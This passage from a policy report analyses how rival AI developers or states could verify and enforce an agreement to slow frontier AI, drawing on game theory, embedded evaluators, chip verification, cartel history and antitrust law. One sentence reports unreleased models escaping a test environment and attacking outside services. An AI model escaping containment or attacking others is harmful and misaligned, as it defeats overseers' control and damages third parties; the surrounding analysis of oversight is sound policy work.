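Fudenberg and Koh add a detection lag to their model of two firms that share the risk of a disaster. Each firm keeps an internal AI model hidden for a time L before releasing it, and the AI model brings in no profit and adds no risk until then. If one firm starts racing, its rival keeps pacing until the first hidden AI model comes out, and then both race forever.

For a middle range of risk, joint pacing survives only if L is at most some maximum, L*. Their formula gives L* for the earlier example, in which a firm's profit grows at α = 2 with its own progress and shrinks at β = 1 with its rival's, and safety moves at *g* = 1/2. The firms discount the future at a rate r = 3 (a higher rate means less patience). The hazard λ is constant whenever the frontier is above the safety threshold.

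Per unit of initial profit, pacing together forever is worth

1/[r − *g*(α − β)] = 1/2.5 = 0.4.

A cheater's profit grows at 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 while its rival is still pacing. After subtracting that growth from the discount rate and adding the hazard, the value of each later moment shrinks at a rate of 1.5 + λ. Once the rival races too, profit grows at only 1, and the value shrinks at 2 + λ. The cheater keeps the lead of L/2 that it built before its rival noticed. Adding the two phases gives the value of cheating:

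B(L) = 1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)].

L* is the lag at which B(L) equals 0.4.

- **At a hazard of 0.9**, B(L) = 0.4167 − 0.0718 × e^(−2.4L). It equals 0.4 when e^(−2.4L) is 0.232, so L* is 1.461/2.4, or about 0.61.
- **At a hazard of 0.6**, B(L) = 0.4762 − 0.0916 × e^(−2.1L). It equals 0.4 when e^(−2.1L) is 0.832, so L* is 0.184/2.1, or about 0.09.

Cutting the hazard by a third shortens the tolerable lag by about 85%. The lag matters only when the hazard is between the two cutoffs given earlier, 0.5 and 1.0. At 1.0 or above, pacing can last no matter how long models stay hidden, because a firm would rather pace than race even if its rival never reacted.

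If full-speed development raises a firm's profit at 70% a year, as in an earlier illustration, one unit of time is about 2.9 years. The two hazards are then about 31% and 21% a year, and the longest tolerable lags are about 21 months and 3 months. These figures assume that firms are very impatient, with a discount rate of 105% a year. With a discount rate of 50%, the lags would be about 52 months and 8 months. Firms that consider the danger moderate could therefore need to know about each other's unreleased models within months, while firms that consider it extreme could wait for years.

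The assumption that hidden models do nothing until their release is unrealistic. Developers use unreleased models to help build the next ones, so a hidden lead can grow faster than the formula allows, which makes cheating more attractive. But unreleased models can also cause harm, and a cheater would run that risk from the start, which makes cheating less attractive. In July 2026, for example, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

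### Choosing what to limit

Members' ability to check each other's compliance depends on what they agree to limit. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sorts possible limits by what they target and what an auditor would need to see. Its proposals are tentative and meant for American regulation, but members of a voluntary agreement also have to choose what to limit.

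| What the agreement limits | What a checker needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | Public information | Leaves internal models alone |
| Number of chips | Records of purchases and data centers | Treats all uses of a chip alike |
| Share of computing power spent on research | Internal usage records | The total can keep growing |
| Age of the models used in AI research | Records of how staff use AI | Does little until AI does much of the research |
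| Measured capability | Tests of internal models | Tests cover only part of what matters |
| Assessed risk | Nearly everything | Depends on the assessors' judgment |

The lower rows are mostly closer to what people fear and harder to check. Anyone can see a release, and accountants could probably verify a chip count, but honest experts can disagree widely about how likely a company is to lose control of its systems.

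AI Futures Project gives example numbers for several possible rules. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Another rule would let a company use AI in its research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days. The nine-month rule would slow progress most when AI was speeding up research most, so people who doubt such a speedup is coming would lose little by accepting the rule.

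The safety share is hard to define because much research makes models both safer and more capable. AI Futures Project proposes that companies publish the results and most of the code from that share, instead of asking auditors to separate safety research from capability research. A company that used the share for capability work would then be paying for research that its competitors could use.

For the long run, the group prefers a limit on assessed risk, based on the average of several outside assessors' estimates. Its example is a limit of roughly 1% existential risk a month for each of three companies, which it calls enormously high and compares with the American aviation standard for a catastrophic failure, one in a billion per flight hour. Such a rule would reward every way of reducing danger, including safer designs that slow nobody down. But a member that failed the assessment could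 always blame the assessors, and the others would have no simple number to settle the argument. A breach of a limit on compute shares, which is a cruder rule, would be easier to prove.

Members will compete on whatever the agreement leaves unrestricted. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, but for cruisers it capped only the size of each ship and its guns. The signatories then raced to build cruisers of the largest permitted size.

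Chips are the likely equivalent in AI. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a developer at full speed spends half its computing power on capability research and that its total computing power doubles every six months. A rule that cut the research share from 50% to 5% would at first reduce the computing power used for that research tenfold. After about 20 months, members who had obeyed the rule throughout would be using as much computing power for capability research as they did before it.

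Chips that members buy during a pause also matter when it ends. At the same rate of growth, a three-year pause would leave members with 64 times as many chips as they had at the start. AI Futures Project calls this unused computing power "dry tinder" because it could feed a sudden surge in AI capability once the agreement dissolved. Limiting chip purchases would address this, but it would also reduce what members could offer their customers, so it is a bigger sacrifice than limiting research alone.

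### Embedded evaluators

Most of these limits can only be checked from inside the company. Competitors have the strongest interest in checking, but they are the people a company least wants to let in. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access, are meant to solve this by telling the other members whether a company complies without revealing how its models work. Amodei calls them the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable, and he points to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff.

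Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior and is itself becoming an embedded evaluator, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, and testing the model alone cannot reveal those. For a restraint agreement, a test at release is too late because it comes after the whole period in which a cheater would have been ahead.

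According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models. METR was assessing the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally, and it had no restraint agreement to enforce. But monitoring such an agreement would also require competitors to let the same outsider examine their unreleased systems, as these four did in the same month.

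In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. It lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, and says they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that it can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

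METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Members would need to know this if they agreed to limit the use of AI to build AI. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and might help rival developers move faster. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

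Anthropic's reason is fair, because inspection reports that helped their readers speed up would undermine an agreement to slow down. But a competitor that reads the report has to take METR's word for the conclusions, so the arrangement works only as far as the members trust the evaluator. They might trust it more if the same team worked inside every member company, or if each member could choose some of the evaluators at the others.

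Access did not remove the uncertainty either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both unsure how to put it together. Green and Porter's firms were uncertain because they could see only a price, but METR saw much more and was still uncertain because the speed of research is hard to measure even from the inside. An agreement to limit acceleration would presumably produce disputes between honest members. An evaluator could check Anthropic's 14-day wait with much less room for argument, because the check needs only two dates.

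Fudenberg and Koh mention METR as an example of how outside evaluators could shorten or eliminate the detection lag. In the illustration above, with a 21% annual hazard and very impatient firms, members could tolerate a lag of about three months. Quarterly reports would only just meet that limit, and monthly reports would meet it easily. METR published its October assessment on November 5, so roughly monthly reports seem feasible, at least on a question the evaluators already know how to examine.

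The access also has to be mutual. If one member is much easier to inspect than another, the more open one takes a larger risk by complying, because it can't hide a breach and its rival may be able to. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but judged that the arrangement did not meet Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access.

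### Checking another country

AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement would be enough to check compliance within the United States. Between countries, the two governments would first have to agree on the auditors, and each would have to worry that the other side could use a state's resources to evade them, rather than only a company's. If the governments had not prepared in advance, AI Futures Project expects they might have to shut down most of their AI chips for a time, because it is easier to verify that a chip is idle than to verify what a running chip is doing.

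Preparation could make it much easier to check compliance. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an extra processor on each AI chip that could prove to outsiders what the chip had been doing. An inspector could then confirm that a data center kept to an agreed limit without reading the code run there. Both governments would have to trust the processor, so they might design it together, or install one made by each side and require their outputs to match. An international body would monitor chip factories and keep a registry of AI chips and data centers, including older chips that lack the processor.

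Inspectors could do much of the checking by sampling. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one finished device in a thousand in detail. If 1,000 devices were faulty, the chance of picking at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Examining about one device in 330 would raise the chance to 95%.

No country has built such a system at scale. In 2026 the American think tank IFP recommended that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation help lead a consortium to develop verification technology and build a fully verifiable data center. It also recommended that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without the other side's cooperation, and that the US–China dialogue on AI be used to prepare verification measures. Much of this would be useful even if the two governments never agreed to slow down, which makes it easier to start now.

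The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. Anthropic's redactions reflect a similar commercial concern. Devices that confirm one fact and reveal nothing else would help with both problems, if engineers can make them trustworthy.

### The time left to respond

Detecting a breach helps only if there is still time to respond. Gan calculates how much time two countries would have during a mutual pause in which both stop capability research but continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind and gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If it secretly resumed capability research on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, because it would have less to learn from the leader as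 the gap closed.

The time the follower would need to catch up through a secret program shrinks even while both sides comply. Both countries keep adding chips, so a later secret program would start with more computing power. After a year of the pause, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

Gan then asks how much monitoring it takes to deter a breach. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a successful secret advance, and 1.0 for an open race, which is what a cheater gets if the other side catches it in time. If a country expects to be caught with probability p, its expected payoff from cheating is p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2, which is no better than 2.5 when p is at least 0.32. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring the countries need to reach that probability.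 Each country must also find the monitoring worth its cost, and mutual restraint gains it only 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 over an open race.

| Month of the pause | Time to respond | Cost of sufficient monitoring, per country | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost of monitoring overtakes the gain from pausing at month 18.9, when the time to respond falls below about 6.9 months. A country would then rather race than pay for the monitoring that makes the pause safe. In this example the agreement fails even though nobody has cheated and the monitoring technology works as well as it did at the start.

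Changing one condition at a time moves the date considerably.

| Condition | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Inspectors also verify that both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
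| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |

The line on computing power strengthens the case for limiting chips as well as research, because the time to respond would not shrink if neither country added computing power. Equal safety research helps by making the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so the countries are willing to pay for more monitoring.

The dates deserve little confidence, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. He also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage as soon as it passes the leader's frozen position. But in his simulation, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still be first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, so a government might not see a temporary loss of the lead as a disaster. A pause still gets harder to police over time as long as both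 sides keep accumulating chips, and that result doesn't depend on his numbers.

A 32% chance of detection is also a low standard. It is enough to deter a government that weighs the payoffs as Gan does, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Reducing the chance of undetected cheating to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, more than either country would pay for in the example.

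Fear of a race can also weaken the agreement. When Gan replaces his chosen risks with those of his scenario, in which a full-speed race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused than restart the race after catching a cheater. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

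Gan has two countries in mind, but his results for close rivals probably fit the leading American developers better than his main example does. If two rivals are equal, a secret advance immediately puts one ahead, and whether the agreement can hold depends on how large a lead it needs before the other can't recover. If six months is enough, the agreement cannot start at the baseline cost of monitoring, but if it takes twelve, the agreement can hold until month 12.4. Embedded evaluators are probably much cheaper than inspections between hostile states, which could make up for the shorter time before a lead becomes decisive.

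## How cartels have punished, compensated and renegotiated

In the models described so far, members who catch a cheater in time race or cut prices until the cheater no longer gains from having cheated. Real cartels have often tried something milder, and the ones that did carry out harsh punishments were more likely to fall apart.

### How long cartels last and what ends them

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews a large body of research on cartels. Cartels lasted about five years on average, though the averages in the larger samples ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. Durations also varied widely within each sample. Many cartels broke up in less than a year, while between 12% and 37% lasted ten years or more. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down.

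A later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010), covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 and a standard deviation of 5.8. The table compares what ended them with what ended the roughly 50 cartel episodes in the review's detailed case studies.

| Main cause of the breakup | Case studies | Prosecuted cartels |
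|---|---|---|
| Outsiders entering or expanding | Just over a third | 9% |
| Disputes over terms | About a quarter | Not counted separately |
| Cheating | Under 10% | 7% |
| World wars | 15% | None |
| Action by the authorities | Just over 10% | 60% |
| A member confessing in return for amnesty | Not counted separately | 21% |

In both sets of cases, secret cheating directly caused fewer than one cartel breakup in ten, although George Stigler expected it to be the main threat to cartels. Members did cheat, sometimes throughout a cartel's life, but the others usually put up with it. In some older samples, as many as 59% of breakups are attributed to cheating, but that category also includes quarrels over terms.

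Prosecuted cartels may not be typical. According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, most estimates suggest that authorities uncover only 10% to 33% of all cartels. Cartels that collapse within months rarely attract an investigation, so 8.1 years is probably too high an average for cartels in general. But prosecutors also stopped some cartels that would have carried on for years. It can also be unclear when a cartel ended. Relations among makers of organic peroxides soured around 1992. Two of them later described this as the end of one cartel and the start of another, while a third thought the same cartel had worked badly for a while.

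A cartel that seems to have ended because of law enforcement can also have ended for commercial reasons. The French company Rhône-Poulenc, already facing prosecution over vitamins, confessed to fixing the price of methionine, a feed additive. That cartel no longer had much effect on the price, because Monsanto had refused to join and was growing fast. Rhône-Poulenc did not mention a second cartel, in the chemical methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market. The European Commission later fined it for that cartel.

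Levenstein and Suslow found that the number of members did not affect a cartel's risk of breaking up, although theory predicts that larger groups are harder to hold together. Earlier studies of this kind also found no effect. One reason may be that groups too large to cooperate never formed cartels. Many large cartels also had a trade association to help run them. However, a cartel was about 3.4 times as likely to break up, without action by the authorities, in a year when one member's income did not cover its interest payments. An AI developer that is running out of money may therefore be a bigger danger to an agreement than an additional member.

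### Why punishment is costly

A punishment has to cancel the gain from cheating, and the other members have to be willing to carry it out. In the earlier payoff table, a developer gets 3 from mutual restraint, 5 from racing against a restrained rival, 0 from restraining alone and 1 from mutual racing. A developer that cheats for one round therefore gains 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, one round of mutual racing afterwards lowers its discounted payoff by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which is too little to cancel the gain. Two rounds lower it by 2 × (0.9 + 0.81) = 3.42, which is enough.

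The victim also loses 3.42 over those two rounds. After the breach, both sides would do better to ignore it and return to restraint immediately. A developer that expects to be forgiven has no reason not to cheat, so the threat deters cheating only if developers expect the victim to carry it out against its own interest.

A punishment that benefits the victim solves this problem. Suppose the cheater must restrain itself for one round while the victim races, and then both return to restraint. The cheater gets 0 in that round instead of 3, a loss of 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, which outweighs its gain of 2. The victim gets 5 instead of 3, so it has no reason to waive the punishment. The cheater also has a reason to accept it, because refusing and racing brings it 1 in that round but leaves the same penalty due in the next, when it would otherwise get 3.

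The drawback for AI is that the victim is rewarded with a round of racing, which increases the danger to everyone. Members would do better to compensate the victim another way.

Levenstein and Suslow found that members had retaliated against a cheater in 19% of the 81 cartels. At any given age, the cartels that had retaliated were about four times as likely as the others to break up without action by the authorities. Retaliation often reflected a disagreement about the terms. When Løgstør, a maker of insulated pipes, refused terms proposed by ABB, the industry leader, prices in major markets fell by 20%. The members kept meeting, though for a time only in groups of two or three.

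The result does not prove that punishment destroys cartels, because members that quarrel are more likely both to punish each other and to give up. It does not prove that threats are useless either, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, and almost every cartel in the sample operated under the threat of retaliation.

### The Sugar Institute

The best record of how cartel members handled cheating comes from the Sugar Institute, a trade association that fourteen American sugar refiners formed in December 1927. Louis Placé, an executive at one of the refiners, wrote more than 500 pages of notes on its meetings between January 1929 and mid-1930. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) uses these notes to compare the cartel with the theory of collusion.

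The refiners agreed to announce their prices openly and to give up nearly every practice that could hide a discount, including quantity discounts, generous credit and cheap storage. They did not agree on prices or quotas. A refiner could still cut its announced price, but its rivals often matched the cut within minutes. Profit margins more than doubled as a share of the price. Outsiders gained as well, and imports of refined sugar rose from less than 0.5% of American consumption to almost 15% in 1933.

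The members met every week, largely because no written code could cover everything. They had to decide, for example, whether a 30-day contract ended on the thirtieth day or on the same date in the following month. They also closed loopholes. When they banned storing sugar in customers' warehouses, some refiners moved it to brokers' warehouses, so the members extended the ban.

Members also expected advance notice from any refiner that meant to depart from a rule. The refiner Savannah nearly resigned because it could not compete with Hershey, a Cuban refiner outside the agreement. The others persuaded it to stay by letting members match Hershey's terms if they named the competitor and the exact territory. A similar clause could help a partial restraint agreement among AI developers by letting members respond to an outsider's stronger model without abandoning every other limit.

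Accused firms got a hearing before rivals retaliated. American, a refiner, accused its rival Federal of secretly cutting prices by loading customers' barges at no charge. The two disagreed over whether "free on board" meant that the seller paid for loading. In another case, an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to prove a forbidden sale but was an ordinary part of the seller's bookkeeping.

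A refiner that cheated once usually confessed, made excuses or blamed its broker, then stopped, and the others did not retaliate. If it kept cheating, they responded only by breaking the same rule themselves. For example, when one refiner let customers take delivery late, its rivals did too. For a short time, the members agreed that all of them could take as long over deliveries as the slowest member. A refiner threatened to have the whole code suspended only in the South, where refiners broke many rules at once.

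In Green and Porter's model, firms fight price wars even when nobody has cheated, whereas the refiners tolerated some cheating to avoid punishing the innocent. Genesove and Mullin argue that the theory neglects how much cartel members can achieve by talking. Meetings let the refiners tell a misunderstanding from a breach and adjust the rules before a dispute turned into a price war.

The refiners' restraint also had a practical cause. They sold through brokers who earned a commission on every sale, and they could hardly tell these brokers to follow the rules one week and ignore them the next. The evidence comes from one member's notes on one industry, so it shows what is possible rather than what is usual.

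Like the refiners, AI developers could respond to small, visible breaches by matching them. If a member started using a new model in its research after 10 days instead of the agreed 14, the others could do the same until it stopped. This would take little effort, and nobody would have to prove bad intent. But if the breach is a secret training run, matching it means starting a race. The refiners could respond mildly because a late delivery gave nobody a lasting advantage.

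### Making up for overselling

A third of the 81 cartels agreed in advance on what a member that sold too much would owe the others. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) draws on about 20 European Commission decisions to describe how members monitored each other's sales and used buy-backs, in which members that had sold too much bought from those that had sold too little.

The producers of lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, agreed on a sales quota for each company. Each company phoned or mailed its sales figures to Kanji Mimoto of the Japanese company Ajinomoto, who prepared monthly scorecards for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from those that had sold less. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that was ahead of its quota had to slow its sales to let the others catch up. If it was still well ahead at the end of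 the year, it bought vitamins from the others. The citric acid cartel had a similar rule, and the US Department of Justice has found the same score sheets and compensation schemes in other international cartels.

Suppose two firms each have a quota of 100 tons, the agreed price is 60 a ton and production costs 20 a ton. One firm sells an extra 10 tons at 55, so the other sells only 90. Without a compensation rule, the first firm would earn an extra 10 × (55 − 20) = 350. With one, it has to buy 10 tons from the other firm at 60, so it loses 50 on the extra sales, and the other firm still sells its 100 tons. Nobody has to prove that the first firm meant to cheat or work out how much profit the second one lost.

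At any given age, cartels with a compensation scheme were about one-seventh as likely as the others to break up without action by the authorities. Some of this difference is probably due to trust, because members that can agree on a scheme are likely to get along better in the first place. The way Levenstein and Suslow counted schemes also exaggerates the difference, because they recorded a scheme if the cartel used one at any point, and a cartel that lasts longer has more time to set one up. The same bias should have made punishment look helpful, yet cartels that punished broke up sooner, so the contrast between compensation and punishment is probably real.

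Compensation depends on honest reports. Cheil, a South Korean lysine producer, gave the other members misleading sales figures. Ajinomoto, whose manager compiled the members' figures, hid 3,500 tons of lysine from the cartel's auditors. An AI agreement would need a record-keeper who doesn't work for any member, which is another use for embedded evaluators.

Compensation among members also does not stop outsiders from taking market share. *The Great Global Vitamins Conspiracy* counts 16 related vitamin cartels, only six of which ended without action by the authorities. Growing Chinese exports were the main reason the vitamin B1, B2 and B6 cartels ended. Chinese producers' share of the world vitamin B6 market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the members abandoned the cartel the following year.

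An AI developer can't hand back what it has learned, but it can wait for the others to catch up, as the vitamin A producers did. Suppose members have agreed to work at half speed, and one secretly works at full speed for three months. It makes three months' worth of progress while the others make one and a half. If it then pauses, the others need another three months to close the gap. Pacing has a practical advantage here over a complete pause, where this remedy would fail because the others could catch up only by breaking the pause themselves.

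Members could also use computing power to compensate each other for breaches. A developer that used too many chips for capability research in one quarter could use that many fewer in the next, or lend the same amount to the others for safety research. This would suit accidental overruns, which are likely if members have to estimate how their staff use thousands of chips. Making the cheater share its discoveries would also remove its advantage, but it would spread the capabilities that the agreement was meant to hold back.

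### Quarrels over shares

Compensation works only if members accept their quotas. Nearly every cartel in the case studies that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed had disputes over terms. The Sugar Institute's members never settled on quotas. In April 1929 American Sugar Refining suggested limiting each refiner to its wartime capacity plus half of any later increase. In August it proposed a fixed share for each firm, which would have cut every share but its own. Neither proposal was adopted, partly because the Institute's lawyer would not allow such an agreement.

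Unequal members disagree because each compares its share with what it could get without an agreement. Suppose two firms earn 100 between them under an agreement and 80 in open competition. If they are evenly matched, equal shares give each firm 50 instead of 40. If a new process would let one firm take 70% of the earnings in open competition, it could earn 56 by leaving, so 50 is no longer enough. Both firms would do at least as well as in competition if the stronger one received anywhere from 56 to 76, but they would have to agree on a figure in that range, and neither can be sure what the other would earn on its own.

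Firms with different costs may not want the same price. American pasta makers failed to collude in the 1930s, when the law briefly allowed it, because the best price for large, efficient firms was very different from the best price for small, inefficient ones.

Rapid change also makes old market shares unacceptable. Jacquemin and colleagues found that Japanese export cartels ended sooner where demand grew faster, although in theory a growing market strengthens a cartel. Symeonidis found collusion most likely in markets with moderate growth. According to Levenstein and Suslow, he explains this by arguing that very rapid growth creates uncertainty and attracts new firms. New technology ended cartels in rubber, zinc, sulphur and nitrate. One maker of laminated tubes reported its cartel to the authorities because the agreement kept it out of the American market, which it wanted to enter.

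AI developers would face all of these pressures at once, because their market, technology and relative positions change within months. Suppose developer A has 400,000 chips and developer B has 100,000, and they agree to limit the number used for capability research. The table shows how many each could use under three rules.

| Rule | At signing | After B has quadrupled its chips |
|---|---|---|
| Each may use 5% of its own chips | A 20,000, B 5,000 | A 20,000, B 20,000 |
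| Each may use 10,000 chips | A 10,000, B 10,000 | A 10,000, B 10,000 |
| Each keeps the number that 5% allowed at signing | A 20,000, B 5,000 | A 20,000, B 5,000 |

The percentage rule raises B's limit as its stock of chips grows, but it gives both developers a reason to buy more. An equal cap removes that reason, but A gives up far more than B on the first day. Fixed quotas look fair at signing, but B will resent them once it has as many chips as A. Revising the limits at set dates by a formula would leave less to argue about than any of these, though the members would have to agree on the formula first.

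The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how a grievance over unequal limits can end an agreement. It fixed Japan's battleship tonnage at 60% of the American and British levels, and Japan came to insist on parity. In 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

### When restraint should end

Members may be more willing to join an agreement, and have less reason to break it, if they know how it can end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI models could end. It assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed and that a few weaker states have not. Members could gradually raise the cap as conditions improved, or end the treaty altogether.

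Finke found that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties in the survey sets out conditions under which its purpose has been achieved and it no longer applies. They mainly deal with states that want to leave early. An AI agreement meant to allow time for safety work would need conditions for ending once its purpose has been achieved.

A good condition for ending the limits would track the real level of risk and be easy for everyone to verify, but these aims conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify but has no connection to risk, and developers can spend the last months preparing to race. Waiting for experts to agree that AI is safe enough is closer to the real concern, but governments may disagree with the experts or with each other about which dangers count. If the rule depends on the absence of AI accidents, anyone who wants to prolong the limits could cause one.

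Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The treaty would impose limits immediately and run for five years, during which a new organization would propose the conditions for relaxing them, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer also committed its members to research before they knew what limits they needed, but it didn't impose limits immediately.

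A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about that long. If an outsider suddenly obtained enough chips to compete, members could leave the treaty before the outsider finished building a data center. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

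Four months' notice may be too long for an agreement among companies. If members work at half speed and an outsider is three months behind, the notice period alone reduces their lead to one month. If they have paused completely, they end up a month behind. Shorter notice would protect their lead better but give the remaining members less warning that one of them was about to race. MIRI's draft treaty sets a longer period of twelve months.

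Withdrawal clauses also cause disputes about whether a departure is legitimate. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and some other parties, including the United States, still consider it bound. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause that required only that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests, and each state judged for itself whether they had.

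The rules for ending an agreement also affect who has more bargaining power. One condition Finke considers would keep the limits in place until the members had created a joint international AI project. If the condition required a particular state to take part, that state could keep everyone else bound by staying out, and could demand concessions for joining. A country that was behind would gain the most from this, because a long pause favors a follower that keeps adding chips, as in Gan's model.

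The member most eager to race can end an agreement that needs a unanimous vote to continue, and the member that benefits most from delay can prolong one that needs a unanimous vote to end. Finke suggests letting a designated group of signatories approve the move to the next phase. Among four AI developers, for example, any three votes could be enough to extend or relax the limits. No single member could then decide the outcome for the others, though one that lost the vote could still give notice and leave.

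## Whether rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

Quotas, compensation and votes on when to relax a limit all require members to meet, exchange figures and write down what they owe each other. Governments can do this freely, but competing companies that did it would create evidence against themselves under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict competition.

An illegal agreement is harder to keep, partly because courts won't enforce it. If restraint agreements were lawful contracts, two developers could include a penalty for breach. In the earlier payoff table, a developer gains 2 by racing against a restrained rival, so a penalty above 2 would remove the temptation even if they dealt with each other only once. German courts enforced cartel contracts for decades after a ruling in 1897. American courts don't enforce such contracts, so members of a private agreement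 in the United States have to rely on retaliation.

Customers and governments can also sue the members. Suppose the risk of a suit lowers each developer's payoff by *f* in every round until the agreement ends. Restraint is worth 3 − *f* per round and cheating 5 − *f*, so the agreement holds if the discount factor is at least 2/(4 − *f*). This threshold is 0.5 without legal risk and rises to 0.67 if *f* is 1. If *f* is 2, no developer is patient enough, because the agreement is worth no more than racing.

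Antitrust authorities deliberately make cartels less stable by offering lenient treatment to the first member that confesses. This gives each member a reason to confess before the others do. About a fifth of the prosecuted cartels that Levenstein and Suslow studied ended this way.

Legal risk can also deter the checks that an agreement needs. To monitor each other, developers would have to share information about unreleased models and training schedules, which antitrust lawyers usually want rivals to keep to themselves. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that fear of legal scrutiny may explain why a joint exercise by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 evaluated only models they had already released. That is a guess, since companies have other reasons to keep unreleased models from competitors. But checks on an agreement would need to cover unreleased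 models, because a cheater would hide its lead there.

### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody, so courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. They have two ways of deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

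Courts condemn some agreements as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them. Price fixing among competitors is the standard example, and agreements among them to limit output usually get the same treatment. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm. The defendants can answer with a benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved it. Plaintiffs usually lose under the rule of reason, so the choice of test often decides the case.

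Buyers who win an antitrust suit can collect three times their loss, and each defendant is liable for the whole sum. The Justice Department can also prosecute companies and executives.

Section 1 applies only to agreements. A company does not violate it by slowing down on its own or by adjusting to what it sees its rivals do. The Supreme Court held in *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) that parallel behavior does not by itself prove a conspiracy. Firms that restrain themselves only because they expect retaliation, as in the economic models, could therefore be acting lawfully, provided they never discuss the restraint with each other.

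Firms can make an illegal agreement without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all the recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices. Although nobody proved that the distributors had talked to each other, the Court found an illegal agreement because each knew the others had received the proposal and then went along with it. A public essay asking rival AI developers to slow down could look similar if they then did so.

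The Sugar Institute, whose members handled cheating patiently, lost its case in the Supreme Court in 1936. The Court objected to the steps refiners had taken together to make sure everyone kept to the announced prices, but not to their announcing prices in advance.

### How a court might treat a pause

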